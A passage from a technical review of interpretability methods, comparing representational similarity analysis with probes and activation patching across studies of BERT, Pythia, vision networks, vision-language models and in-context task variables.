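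For *him*, the wrong noun scores 0.715 and the absent noun scores 0.691, both far above the 0.524 for the correct subject of a verb. Every hypothesis contains the verb or pronoun itself and exaggerates the noun's share equally, so only differences within a row are informative. Lepori and McCoy also advise against comparing rows, because the sentences have different structures.

The null score can be high for other reasons too. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, tested whether a language model arranges phrases like *icy water* and *boiling water* in the same way as Celsius temperatures. They took the differences between vectors within each set, such as from *icy water* to *boiling water* or from 1 °C to 100 °C, and correlated the distances between these difference vectors in one set with those in the other. The correlation was 0.62, but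 it still averaged 0.31 when they shuffled the words, because difference vectors that share an endpoint resemble each other under any pairing. In their tests of metaphors such as "argument is war", the threshold for significance at the 5% level ranged from 0.54 to 0.87.

Lepori and McCoy's comparison between the two nouns in the sentence is more convincing than their comparison with a random noun absent from it. The two nouns in the sentence always match each other and the verb in number. If the random noun could differ in number, part of its lower score would come from that difference rather than from information in BERT's representations about which noun was present.

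### The main word of a sentence

Lepori and McCoy then turned to whole sentences. In dependency grammar, the main verb is the head of the sentence, the word on which all the others directly or indirectly depend. They used BERT's vector for its start-of-sentence marker as the sentence vector. Each hypothesis now consisted of the GloVe vectors for one kind of word, and the null hypothesis used a verb that was not in the sentence.

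| Sentences | Verb | Subject | Subject's adjective | Object | Object's adjective | Absent verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The painter swims* | 0.221 | 0.104 | – | – | – | −0.034 |
| The same with an adjective | 0.218 | 0.113 | 0.148 | – | – | 0.010 |
| *The person moves a lamp* | 0.301 | 0.113 | – | 0.185 | – | 0.017 |
| The same with two adjectives | 0.313 | 0.094 | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.055 | 0.014 |

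The verb scores highest throughout, as dependency grammar would suggest. Lepori and McCoy have no explanation for why the object scores higher than the subject. Comparing the verb with either noun is harder to control than comparing the two nouns. Each position has ten possible words, but the distances between those words in GloVe are not matched across positions. If the ten verbs fell into clear groups and the ten subjects did not, the verb hypothesis could score higher for that reason alone. Swapping the nouns between subject and object positions would remove this problem for those two positions, but verbs and nouns can't be swapped.

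A newer study, *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), gives a less favourable picture of what sentence vectors reflect. It compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its passive version, which describes the same event, and with a version that swaps the two people. People judged similarity partly by who did what to whom, but in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, similarity between sentence vectors followed the form of the sentence instead. Shared words may explain part of this result, because the swapped sentence contains the same words as the original, while the passive adds *was* and *by*. A second experiment with a wider range of constructions led to the same conclusion.

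Denning and colleagues also found little sign of these roles in any subset of a layer's units. But some attention heads, which control how much each word's vector draws on the others, captured the roles well. A verb's vector can therefore reflect its subject even if the roles barely affect the distances between whole sentences.

### Why the classifiers failed

In an appendix, Lepori and McCoy report that they tried to answer the same questions with probes and had little success. Each probe received BERT's vector for the verb joined to the GloVe vector of one other word in the sentence. One probe predicted whether that other word was the subject. In the prepositional sentences, five of the six candidate words are not the subject, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right about 83% of the time. The probe also reached 83% accuracy, but it identified only 0.3% of the subjects. The probes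 for the non-argument noun and for the pronouns also did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

The design explains much of this failure. If g is the word's GloVe vector, b is BERT's vector for the verb, and u, v and c are fitted, a linear classifier answers "yes" when

u·g + v·b + c > 0

The sum contains one term for the word and one for the verb, but none that depends on how well the two match. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, give this derivation for classifiers that decide whether one word names a category that another belongs to. Such a classifier can learn that *animal* often names a category, but it will then accept the pair *sofa* and *animal* as readily as *cat* and *animal*.

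In "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and "The cars by the doctors are ugly", each noun has the same u·g term in both sentences. The verb's term can differ between the sentences, but within each one it is the same for both nouns, so it only shifts the threshold. Whichever noun ranks higher in one sentence therefore also ranks higher in the other. The classifier can label at most three of the four nouns correctly, which limits its accuracy over such a pair of sentences to 92%, even if BERT's vector identifies the subject perfectly. A classifier that learned only to recognise nouns would get 83%, no better than always answering "no".

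A probe can test whether the two vectors match if it includes products of their entries. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) adds such products to classifiers for pairs of words. GloVe and BERT vectors have different lengths and their dimensions don't correspond, so the probe would need a weight for every combination of a GloVe entry and a BERT entry, or 230,400 in all.

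A simpler method is to leave out the candidate word and probe only the verb's vector. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, trained probes with a hidden layer on 4,000 sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge". Each probe had to predict a property of one word from BERT's last-layer vector for another. The verb's vector strongly reflected whether the subject was singular or plural and whether it was animate, although the verb's form indicated neither. Probes on the vectors of words other than the subject predicted the subject's gender with about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the GloVe vectors of these other words were at chance, so the information came from BERT's use of context.

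The appendix therefore shows a limit of that classifier design, not of probes in general. But Klafka and Ettinger's results also support Lepori and McCoy's main reason for using RSA. Probes recovered information about several context words from each vector, often almost perfectly, and two nearly perfect scores don't show which word the vector reflects more.

A fairer comparison would train one probe to predict the subject from the verb's vector and another to predict the non-argument noun. The two tasks would have the same possible answers, because the same nouns fill both positions. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) used a similar task, in which a probe predicts the identity of a neighbouring word. If the subject and non-argument probes both scored near 100%, description length could still rank them, though not necessarily in the same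 order as RSA.

### Word classes during training

Papadimitriou and Prince tested the same hypotheses on 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B, another language model. At each checkpoint, they tested both the input embeddings and the output embeddings, a separate set of word vectors that the model uses to score possible next words. The two sets of embeddings matched the hypotheses to a similar degree, and the figures below are for the input embeddings. The hypotheses were human similarity ratings, distances between GloVe vectors, category matrices for parts of speech, Wiktionary tags and VerbNet's verb classes, and the random grouping described earlier.

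In Pythia, the correlation with the SimLex ratings came close to its final value within 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. The correlations with parts of speech, Wiktionary tags and verb classes peaked after about 15% of training and then settled at a lower level. OLMo was similar, except that its correlation with parts of speech bent sharply at about the same point and then kept rising. Pythia had an exception too, as its correlation with the matrix that combined parts of speech and Wiktionary tags rose more steadily than the others and ended highest.

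The largest scores were for meaning. One of the rating sets, WordSim, has separate lists for similar words, such as *car* and *truck*, and for words that are only related, such as *car* and *road*. By the end of training, Pythia's embeddings correlated at 0.56 with the similarity ratings and at 0.21 with the relatedness ratings. GloVe vectors correlated at 0.59 and 0.50, so Pythia's embeddings distinguish similarity from relatedness much more sharply than GloVe does. This comparison is easier to interpret than one between ratings and word classes, because both lists contain human ratings of word pairs.

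The syntactic scores were lower, but matrices with many small classes have a low maximum score. With a hundred classes of equal size, Kendall's tau-a can't exceed 0.02, and even tau-b, which corrects for ties, can't exceed 0.14. The lower scores therefore don't by themselves show that the embeddings reflect syntax less than meaning.

The embeddings kept changing long after the peak. Between step 20,000 and the end of training, the pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as *neutrino* and *neutrinos*. This hardly affects the score for any broad hypothesis, because each such pair fills one cell among millions. Distances also matched differences in frequency rank more and more closely throughout training.

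Among the 1,000 most frequent words, only the top 100 entirely lost the arrangement of their random starting vectors. The less frequent words kept traces of it. No linguistic theory predicts these traces, so they lower the score of any hypothesis that includes those words.

The RSA score for part of speech can fall even if the embeddings lose no information about it. Suppose that embeddings differ in only two independent ways, noun against verb and common against rare, and that each division splits the words in half. If the two differences are equally large, the score is 0.71 (Pearson, with squared Euclidean distances). If training then doubles the distance between common and rare words and changes nothing else, the score falls to 0.24, but a linear probe can still classify part of speech as well as before. Something like this is plausible in Pythia, because the match with frequency rank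 rises steadily, but only probes on the same checkpoints could show whether part of speech remained equally easy to decode.

Word frequency is also a possible confound, as Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge. Grammatical words such as *the* and *of* are far more common than most nouns, so words of the same class tend to have similar frequencies. Including a frequency matrix in a multiple regression would partly separate the effects of frequency and word class. A probe would also need a frequency control, because it could use a word's high frequency to classify it as grammatical.

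### Structure that appears and then fades

With real words, nobody knows which matrix an ideal model should match, so Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, used toy languages with known classes. They began by asking why language models place similar contexts near each other, when research on "neural collapse" suggests they would not. A long passage rarely occurs twice, so in training each context has a single correct next word. For classifiers trained this way with equally common labels, that research predicts a last layer in which all inputs with the same label share one vector and all labels are equally far apart. Contexts followed by *truck* would then be no closer to contexts followed by *car* than to those followed by *dog*.

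In the simplest language, an input consists of an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The model has to predict one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE. Under the training objective, RED_CIRCLE is no more related to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR. Each of the 800 inputs has its own number, so no input occurs with two different labels.

Zhao and colleagues compared the last layer with two hypothesis similarity matrices. In the semantic matrix, two inputs have a similarity of 2 if they share colour and shape, 1 if they share only one of them, and 0 if they share neither. In the label matrix, two inputs have a similarity of 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise. The network's matrix contains the dot products of its last-layer activation vectors.

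They trained small transformers for 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data. By epoch 30, the largest model clearly showed the semantic pattern, and some models had RSA scores close to 1. These scores later fell, while the correlation with the label matrix rose throughout training. Larger models matched the semantic matrix better early on and the label matrix better at the end, so the early structure was not a side effect of having too few units.

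Shared input words can't explain a score near 1. If the three variants of each colour and shape are equally common, a matrix that counts shared words correlates with the semantic matrix at only 0.48.

The two hypotheses overlap considerably, however. With eight equally common labels, the semantic and label matrices correlate at 0.71, so a network that had collapsed completely, and retained no information about colour or shape beyond the label, would still score 0.71 for semantic structure. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of inputs with different labels, for which the label matrix is constant. The semantic score again rose early and fell later.

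The other two languages are closer to real ones. In one, the class of a sentence's object depends on the classes of its subject and verb, and some verb classes are much more common than others. In the other, brackets mark a tree, and the class of the final word depends on the nearest word in a particular position relative to it in the tree. Networks trained on either language went through an early semantic phase, but those trained on the tree language needed more training to reach it (the paper's example is from epoch 200), and traces of the semantic pattern remained after 10,000 epochs. Networks with only 8 or 16 units per layer kept more of it than wider ones.

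Zhao and colleagues explain the early phase with a simpler model that adds up one vector per input word. When training adjusts the vector for *red* to improve the prediction for one red circle, it also moves every other input that contains *red*. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the starting weights, the first training step pushes inputs together according to the attributes they share. If training later reaches the lowest possible error, the semantic pattern disappears when the model scales all activation vectors to the same length, but remains otherwise.

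A probe for colour would not detect this change. In a layer that matches the semantic matrix exactly, colour accounts for 40% of the variance, and a linear probe can classify it perfectly. After a complete collapse, colour accounts for only about 14%, but the probe still succeeds because a linear classifier can divide eight equally distant points into any two groups. A control task that assigned arbitrary labels to the eight outputs would reveal the change. Before the collapse, a linear probe can't separate red circles and blue squares from red squares and blue circles, but afterwards it can, so selectivity for colour would fall to zero.

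A researcher who tested only the final model might conclude from a low RSA score that the model had never grouped inputs by colour and shape. The choice of layer also matters, because in the colour and shape language, semantic structure could remain visible in earlier and middle layers after the last layer had largely collapsed.

It is less clear how often this happens in full-sized language models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times and may never reach the late phase. Pythia's early syntactic peak looks similar, but it occurs in vectors for single words, whereas the collapse occurs in the last layer's vectors for whole contexts. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when all the training data are new. Researchers could test this by comparing the last layer of successive Pythia or OLMo checkpoints with a semantic matrix and a matrix based only on the next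 word.

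## Shape and category in vision networks

Zhao and colleagues could make colour and shape independent because they invented the language, but photographs are harder to control. Animals tend to have rounded outlines, fur and grass behind them, while tools tend to have straight edges, smooth surfaces and plain backgrounds. A category matrix for animals and tools can therefore score well on a layer that responds only to outline, texture or background, which is the mimic effect with natural confounds instead of planted pixels.

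Finer hypotheses have the same problem. Human visual cortex seems to represent animals on a scale from more to less animate, and a matrix based on the biological family tree might fit this scale. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* attributes the scale to how much animals resemble human faces and bodies. A good fit would therefore not show that the cortex represents the family tree.

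### Image sets that cross shape with category

*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) uses 54 photographs from six categories: minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools. Each category contains one object of each of nine shape types, so every object has a similarly shaped counterpart in every other category. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) adds a set of 32 images that crosses animals and non-animals with elongated and compact shapes. Both sets are greyscale with plain backgrounds, but the objects keep their texture.

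The hypothesis matrices came from people, who arranged the images by similarity, once for shape and once for category. For the 54 images, the two matrices correlate at 0.006. For the 32 images, they correlate at 0.48, although matrices of zeros and ones built from the same labels would correlate at about −0.03. The four people who rated this set probably saw animals as more alike in shape than the design intended. Because of the higher correlation, Zeman and colleagues used partial correlations for this set.

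They also trained a classifier on simple descriptors of the edges in each image, and tested it on shapes or categories it had not been trained with. It identified shape with 87.5% accuracy in the smaller set and 69% in the larger. Its accuracy for category was 37.5% and 10%, below the 50% and 17% expected from guessing. This rules out a category difference in those descriptors, but not in finer details of the images.

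### Category in convolutional networks

Both studies tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The networks had been trained to sort ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. Zeman and colleagues report these Spearman correlations for the last layer before the class probabilities.

| Network | 32 images: shape | 32 images: category | 54 images: shape | 54 images: category |
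|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Shape was usually significant from the first layer on. Category stayed around or below the significance threshold until the last few layers and peaked in the last one. Zeman and colleagues conclude that the networks represent category independently of shape. But shape remains prominent, scoring higher than category in half of the eight comparisons.

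It is uncertain whether shape or category is more prominent in the last layer. Kubilius and colleagues described category as much weaker than shape on the same 54 images. Zeman and colleagues say the later table reproduces the earlier results for three of the networks, but it shows category ahead of shape in two of the three. They don't explain the difference.

Kubilius and colleagues got similar correlations when they replaced the photographs with silhouettes, so texture cannot explain the match with category. Since a silhouette contains only an outline, the outlines must carry some information about category that people's ratings of overall shape leave out. So although the networks' category scores are independent of rated shape, they may still depend on shape in other ways.

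The same paper distinguishes information that a linear classifier could extract from information that dominates a representation. It uses nine invented shapes that combine three outlines (tall, square and wide) with three styles (spiky, smooth and cubic). People grouped these shapes by style, and so did the upper layers of the deep networks. The distances between shapes in a simple bank of edge filters did not match people's judgements, although a classifier could learn the styles from the filters' outputs. With only nine images, though, the classifier's success would be informative only if it were tested on new shapes.

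### Animals and objects that look like animals

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy, Unlike Human Behavior*, separated what an object is from what it looks like. They used nine sets of three images, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The animacy matrix groups the cow-shaped mug with the mug, while the appearance matrix groups it with the cow. The two matrices correlate at 0.07, so a layer that matched the animacy matrix perfectly would also correlate with the appearance matrix at 0.07.

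Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, repeated the test with 99 images and more networks. The table gives Pearson correlations, and the networks' scores come from their last layers.

| Source of the distances | Images | Animacy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's similarity judgements | 27 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
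| VGG-19 | 27 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 27 | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| AlexNet | 99 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, trained on images with misleading textures | 99 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet, trained on more everyday categories | 99 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| AlexNet with feedback connections | 99 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| CLIP's image encoder | 99 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The networks other than CLIP group lookalikes with ordinary objects. The appearance matrix was a better fit for the part of human visual cortex that responds to object categories.

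Texture is an obvious confound, since a mug and a cow mug are made of the same material. Training AlexNet on misleading textures raised the share of its decisions that followed shape rather than texture from 43% to about 73%, but hardly changed the two RSA scores. Texture is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the retrained network may still represent texture.

Duyck and colleagues also retrained AlexNet's last two layers to classify lookalikes with animals, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. This amounts to training a probe with one hidden layer. The retrained network reached 93.2% validation accuracy, compared with 90.9% for a version that classified lookalikes with objects. The earlier layers thus supported both groupings about equally well, while the original network's output distances matched one grouping at 0.60 and the other at 0.07.

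The comparison is imperfect because the probe and the RSA scores apply to different layers. Also, the lookalike images came from a web search while the other training images came from an existing collection, so the classifier could have used differences in photographic style. Still, a researcher who relied on the RSA scores alone would have missed how easily a classifier can learn the animal-like appearance.

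After retraining, the appearance score rose to 0.57, but this adds little to the classification results. The retrained network has two output units, and the Pearson correlation between two pairs of numbers is always 1 or −1, so each distance shows only whether the network put two images in the same class.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, placed lookalikes equally far from animals and from objects, so the pattern in the older networks is not universal. This does not establish that language caused the difference, because CLIP and AlexNet differ in training data as well as task. Duyck and colleagues report that a separate evaluation of many other networks in a 2024 competition again found lookalikes grouped with objects.

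### Networks trained on shape, texture or colour

Crossed test images control a network's input during the analysis but not its training data. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, controlled both. They generated 100,000 images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the images by shape, texture or colour. They then used linear probes to predict all three features from the upper layers.

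In the untrained network, the probes decoded every feature better than chance. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training the network raised probe accuracy on the feature it had to report, unless accuracy was already perfect, and lowered it on the other two, though not to chance.

When two features predicted the correct answer equally well, the networks more strongly represented the one that had been easier to decode before training. They represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, the weaker feature was harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted every label. A network may therefore not represent both shape and category if the two always go together in training.

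Hermann and Lampinen also compared the networks' dissimilarity matrices with each other. The training task affected these correlations much more than the architecture or the layer did, which agrees with the probes. But the two methods differ for texture. Probes decoded texture very well from every tested layer of the networks trained on it, yet the matrices of two such networks correlated at only 0.41 on average, so networks can make the same feature easy to decode while arranging the images differently. The figure was 0.62 both for two networks trained on shape and for two untrained networks, where texture was the hardest feature to decode.

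This limits how well any hypothesis matrix can do. If the matrices of n networks correlate with each other at r on average, a single hypothesis matrix cannot have a mean Pearson score above

√( (1 + (n − 1)r) / n )

For five networks, the highest score a hypothesis can reach is 0.73 if their average correlation with each other is 0.41, and 0.83 if it is 0.62. A texture hypothesis can therefore score lower than a shape hypothesis only because networks trained on texture correlate less with each other.

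Hermann and Lampinen also warn that an easy feature can dominate the similarity between networks even when they also represent a harder one, which Lampinen and colleagues later showed in more detail. AlexNet and ResNet-50 are old convolutional networks, so the order of preference among colour, shape and texture may not hold for current models.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to test the layers of 25 such models for shape cues that separate an object from its background, such as convexity and symmetry. The models' training task made a significant difference in five of six test conditions. The architecture alone therefore does not determine sensitivity to shape, and results for one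 transformer may not apply to another. These probes do not measure how prominent the cues are.

In a vision-language model, the layers' response to an image can also depend on the accompanying text. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, studied this in Qwen 2.5 VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. They put the text before the image so that it could affect the vectors for the image patches. The main test images contained two or three objects, each with one of six colours and one of six shapes.

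One experiment used linear probes to predict whether an object was relevant to a question. For example, if the question is "What shapes are above the green square?", only the object above the square is relevant. The probes' accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late layers. With no text, or with a description of objects instead of a question, accuracy was at chance in every layer.

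A second experiment measured how strongly the vectors reflected each colour and shape. To find a direction for red, for example, Song and colleagues averaged the vectors of all red objects and subtracted the average over all objects. They measured how far each object's vectors extended along this direction. They calculated the directions from images without text and then compared prompts.

The prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" increased the values along the shape directions much more than along the colour directions, compared with a neutral description. A prompt about colour did the opposite. When the prompt asked for the shape in front of another, the values for both the front object's colour and its shape rose, although the prompt named neither. Values for colours and shapes absent from the image changed little, so the vectors had not just become longer in every direction.

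In questions about position, the representation of the relevant object's colour and shape became stronger several layers after the probes could first identify that object. A probe is well suited to detecting the earlier change, because information about relevance appears where there was none. In the later change, information that was already present takes up more of the variance. RSA can detect this increase, but a probe that already classifies colour and shape perfectly cannot.

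Song and colleagues' appendix includes RSA with shape and colour matrices for 36 images. To see how sensitive such scores can be, suppose an idealised layer places six shapes equally far apart and six colours equally far apart in perpendicular directions, and encodes nothing else. The table gives Pearson scores for all 36 combinations, using squared Euclidean distances and matrices of zeros and ones.

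| Distance between shapes, relative to colours | Shape score | Colour score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 20% larger | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 50% larger | 0.90 | 0.27 |

If a prompt increased the shape differences by 20%, the two RSA scores would become very different, although a linear probe could still classify both features perfectly. An RSA score for a vision-language model is therefore specific to the prompt as well as the set of images.

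Song and colleagues used simple coloured shapes for these measurements, so their results do not show whether category becomes prominent only in the last layers, as it did in the convolutional networks. The crossed photographs could test that. The "visual anagrams" that Boger and Firestone (2026) used in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* could allow a stricter test. People see these generated images as different things depending on how they are turned, so an animate and an inanimate object can share nearly all their lower-level features. Researchers testing networks would still need to balance orientation, because rotating an image usually changes a network's activations.

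### Variation unrelated to the category

Even when the images are perfectly crossed, other differences between the images affect the distances. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, propose a measure that excludes such differences when comparing two networks, or a network with a brain. For a pair of categories, such as cats and dogs, they find the direction in each system that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which indicates how cat-like or dog-like the image is in that system. They correlate the two systems' decision variables across images of the same category.

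In a simulation, two systems had partly correlated decision variables, along with added shared fluctuations that were unrelated to the task. The correlation between the decision variables hardly changed, but the RSA score soon levelled off because the shared fluctuations outweighed everything else.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each system has two units. The first holds a normally distributed decision variable with variance 1, and the two systems' decision variables correlate at ρ. The second responds to the brightness of the image, identically in both systems, with variance v. Over many images, the Pearson correlation between the two matrices of squared Euclidean distances is

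(ρ² + v²) / (1 + v²)

The last column of the table gives the score for a comparison with a hypothesis matrix instead of a second system. In this case, the first unit is −1 for one category and +1 for the other, the categories are equally common, and brightness is independent of category. The score is then 1/√(1 + 2v²).

| Variance of brightness | Two systems, ρ = 0 | Two systems, ρ = 0.5 | Category matrix |
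|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.17 |

When brightness has four times the variance of the decision variable, two systems with unrelated decision variables score almost as high as two whose decision variables correlate at 0.5. With a category matrix, variation in brightness lowers the score because brightness is not part of the hypothesis.

The simulation does not show how often this happens in practice. Qian and colleagues also compared recordings from two monkeys with 43 ImageNet networks, including several vision transformers, on 3,200 images in eight categories. Decision variables correlated at 0.57 between the two monkeys and at 0.29 on average between networks and monkeys. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy resembled the monkeys less (a correlation of −0.70), and RSA on category averages showed the same decline. The two measures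 generally agreed in these data.

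## Task variables, and whether the network uses them

A task variable is a property that an input has only because of the task, unlike its colour, shape or part of speech. For example, if a prompt defines a calendar in which Monday comes straight after Wednesday, Monday's position in that calendar is a task variable, and the next prompt can change it. Task variables are easy to separate from confounds like word frequency, because the same word can take every value of the variable. The network also needs them to answer correctly, so researchers can change a layer's activations and check whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts.

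### An order imposed by the prompt

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, gave eight language models prompts that scrambled the order of the weekdays, months, clock hours, zodiac signs or musical notes. Earlier research had found that weekdays lie on a circle in the activations of language models, so a scrambled weekday order conflicts with the circular order a model may already have learned.

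After stating the new order, the prompt asked what comes a certain number of steps after a given day. David and Fomin used 36 prompts for each day, combining six wordings with step counts from one to six. They recorded the activation vector at the last token of each prompt, three quarters of the way through the network, and averaged each day's 36 vectors into a centroid. They then subtracted the mean of all the centroids from each one and measured the cosine distances between them. Without the subtraction, a large component common to all the vectors hides the order. The average cosine similarity was then 0.986 for neighbours in the new order and 0.979 for neighbours in the usual order.

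For a cycle of N items, the hypothesis matrix is

Tᵢⱼ = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|)

where i and j are positions in the order. This counts the steps between two items the short way round, so the first and last of seven days are at distance 1. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation. The 21 pairs of days have only three different distances in the template, which limits the score to 0.94 if the layer's own distances are all different. The table gives average scores over ten scrambled orders.

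| Model | Days: imposed order | Months: imposed order | Days: usual order | Months: usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

In the largest models, the imposed order almost completely replaced the usual one. Qwen-9B kept the usual order of the weekdays.

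David and Fomin tested the scores by shuffling the centroid labels 2,000 times for each scrambled order. A cycle of seven looks the same from any starting point and in either direction, so 14 of the 5,040 possible orders produce the same template. The p-value therefore can't fall much below 14/5,040, or about 0.003, however well the layer fits. All ten scrambles of the weekdays reached p ≤ 0.008 in both Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B. With twelve months, the minimum p-value from this symmetry is negligible, and no shuffle matched the original score.

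A probe for position would be hard to interpret here because it could fit any order of the seven centroids, and new questions would only use the same seven days.

However, averaging over questions creates a confound for the twelve-item cycles. Just before a model answers, its last activation vector probably reflects the answer. The correct answers for one month are the six months that follow it in the imposed order, and the answers for the next month include five of those six. If the vector reflected only the answer, and all answers were equally far apart, the squared distance between two centroids would be proportional to the number of steps between the months. The RSA score would then be 1 even if the model did not represent the months in a circle. The models were often wrong on questions with several steps, which would weaken this effect but not remove it.

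The weekday results pass two checks that avoid the problem. With only one-step questions, which have a different answer for each day, Gemma-31B still scored 0.67 for the imposed order. When the prompt mentioned a day but asked nothing about the order, its score for the imposed order was 0.52 higher than for the usual order.

A prompt can also impose a different kind of structure. When David and Fomin arranged the weekdays in a family tree, the distances between their representations followed differences in depth, with scores of 0.67 for Gemma-31B and 0.68 for Qwen-27B. In trees of arbitrary nouns, parent-child pairs were the furthest apart. The layer therefore reflected the tree's levels much more than its links, and a matrix of tree distances would have fitted poorly.

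### Swapping one day for another

Activation patching replaces an activation vector in one run of a network with a vector from another run, and records how the output changes. David and Fomin gave Gemma-31B prompts about one day and replaced the activations at that day's name with those of another day. For example, when the prompt asked about Monday and they inserted Friday, the model always answered with the day after Friday, using the order imposed by the prompt if there was one and the usual order otherwise. Random vectors of the same length produced the predicted answer only as often as expected by chance.

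This experiment shows that the model uses the identity of the day and applies the order from the prompt but, as David and Fomin acknowledge, not that it uses the circle. The patch and the RSA score also concern different positions in the prompt. The activations followed the imposed order at the end of the prompt, but the patch replaced those at the day's name, which still followed the usual order.

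There are two more reasons for caution. Gemma-31B answered all one-step questions correctly, but when it didn't write out each step, it averaged only 57% over one to six steps. If it could read positions off the circle, one might expect three steps to be nearly as easy as one. Also, a model doesn't need a well-formed circle to follow an imposed order. Qwen-9B scored only 0.10 for the imposed order of the weekdays, but still gave the answer predicted by that order in 89% of patched runs at its best layer, although this was an early layer, where patches at the wrong word also had some effect.

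### Roles and bindings

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for roles instead of positions. Their prompts contained two sequences of random tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, then a third sequence without its last token. Llama 3.1 70B completed 95% of these prompts correctly. The tokens were random, so the model couldn't rely on which words usually go together.

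They first looked for the attention heads responsible, using a form of patching called causal mediation analysis. They built pairs of prompts in which the same token played role A in one and role B in the other, and moved a head's output between them. If y is the correct answer and y′ is the answer that the other role would require, the score for a head is

s = [z*(y′) − z*(y)] − [z(y′) − z(y)]

where z is the model's raw score for an answer before the patch and z* is its score afterwards. A high s means that the patch pushed the model toward the answer for the other role. A second version swapped the tokens and kept the roles.

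This identified three groups of heads. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" relate each token to the others in its sequence. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" predict the next role. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token with that role. Removing the top heads of any group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to near zero, while removing other heads had little effect until almost none were left.

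Yang and colleagues then used RSA to test what these heads carry. They varied the answer's role and its token independently, so that a head carrying the role would produce two blocks of similar prompts in the similarity matrix, and a head carrying the token would produce narrow diagonal bands. The retrieval heads showed bands. The first two groups mainly showed blocks, but also faint bands, so their outputs still depended partly on the token.

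Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens, and it was over 98% accurate on entirely different tokens. Some part of the heads' output therefore encodes the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are, which the similarity matrices could not show. The matrices show that the output also contains more than this part.

The same three stages appeared in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models tested, but not clearly in GPT-2, which did poorly on the task. A circuit can exist before it is strong enough to produce correct answers. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel found that patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on single-example prompts from 17% to 88%.

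In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch, partly on a task that requires linking names to attributes. For example, the correct answer after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is *tall*. A network might solve this by giving each name and its attribute the same label, called a binding ID. Causal mediation identified two heads in the first layer that appeared to read this label.

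For the similarity matrix, Li and Webb wrote 20 problems in two versions each. Both versions asked about the same name, but its pair came first in one and second in the other. A head that carries the binding ID should produce two blocks, one for each position, while a head that carries the name should produce a diagonal linking the two versions of each problem. The first-layer heads showed two strong blocks, and the heads that fetch the attribute showed both blocks and a diagonal. Since the ID always matched the position of the pair, the matrix can't distinguish an abstract label from a record of whether the pair came first or second.

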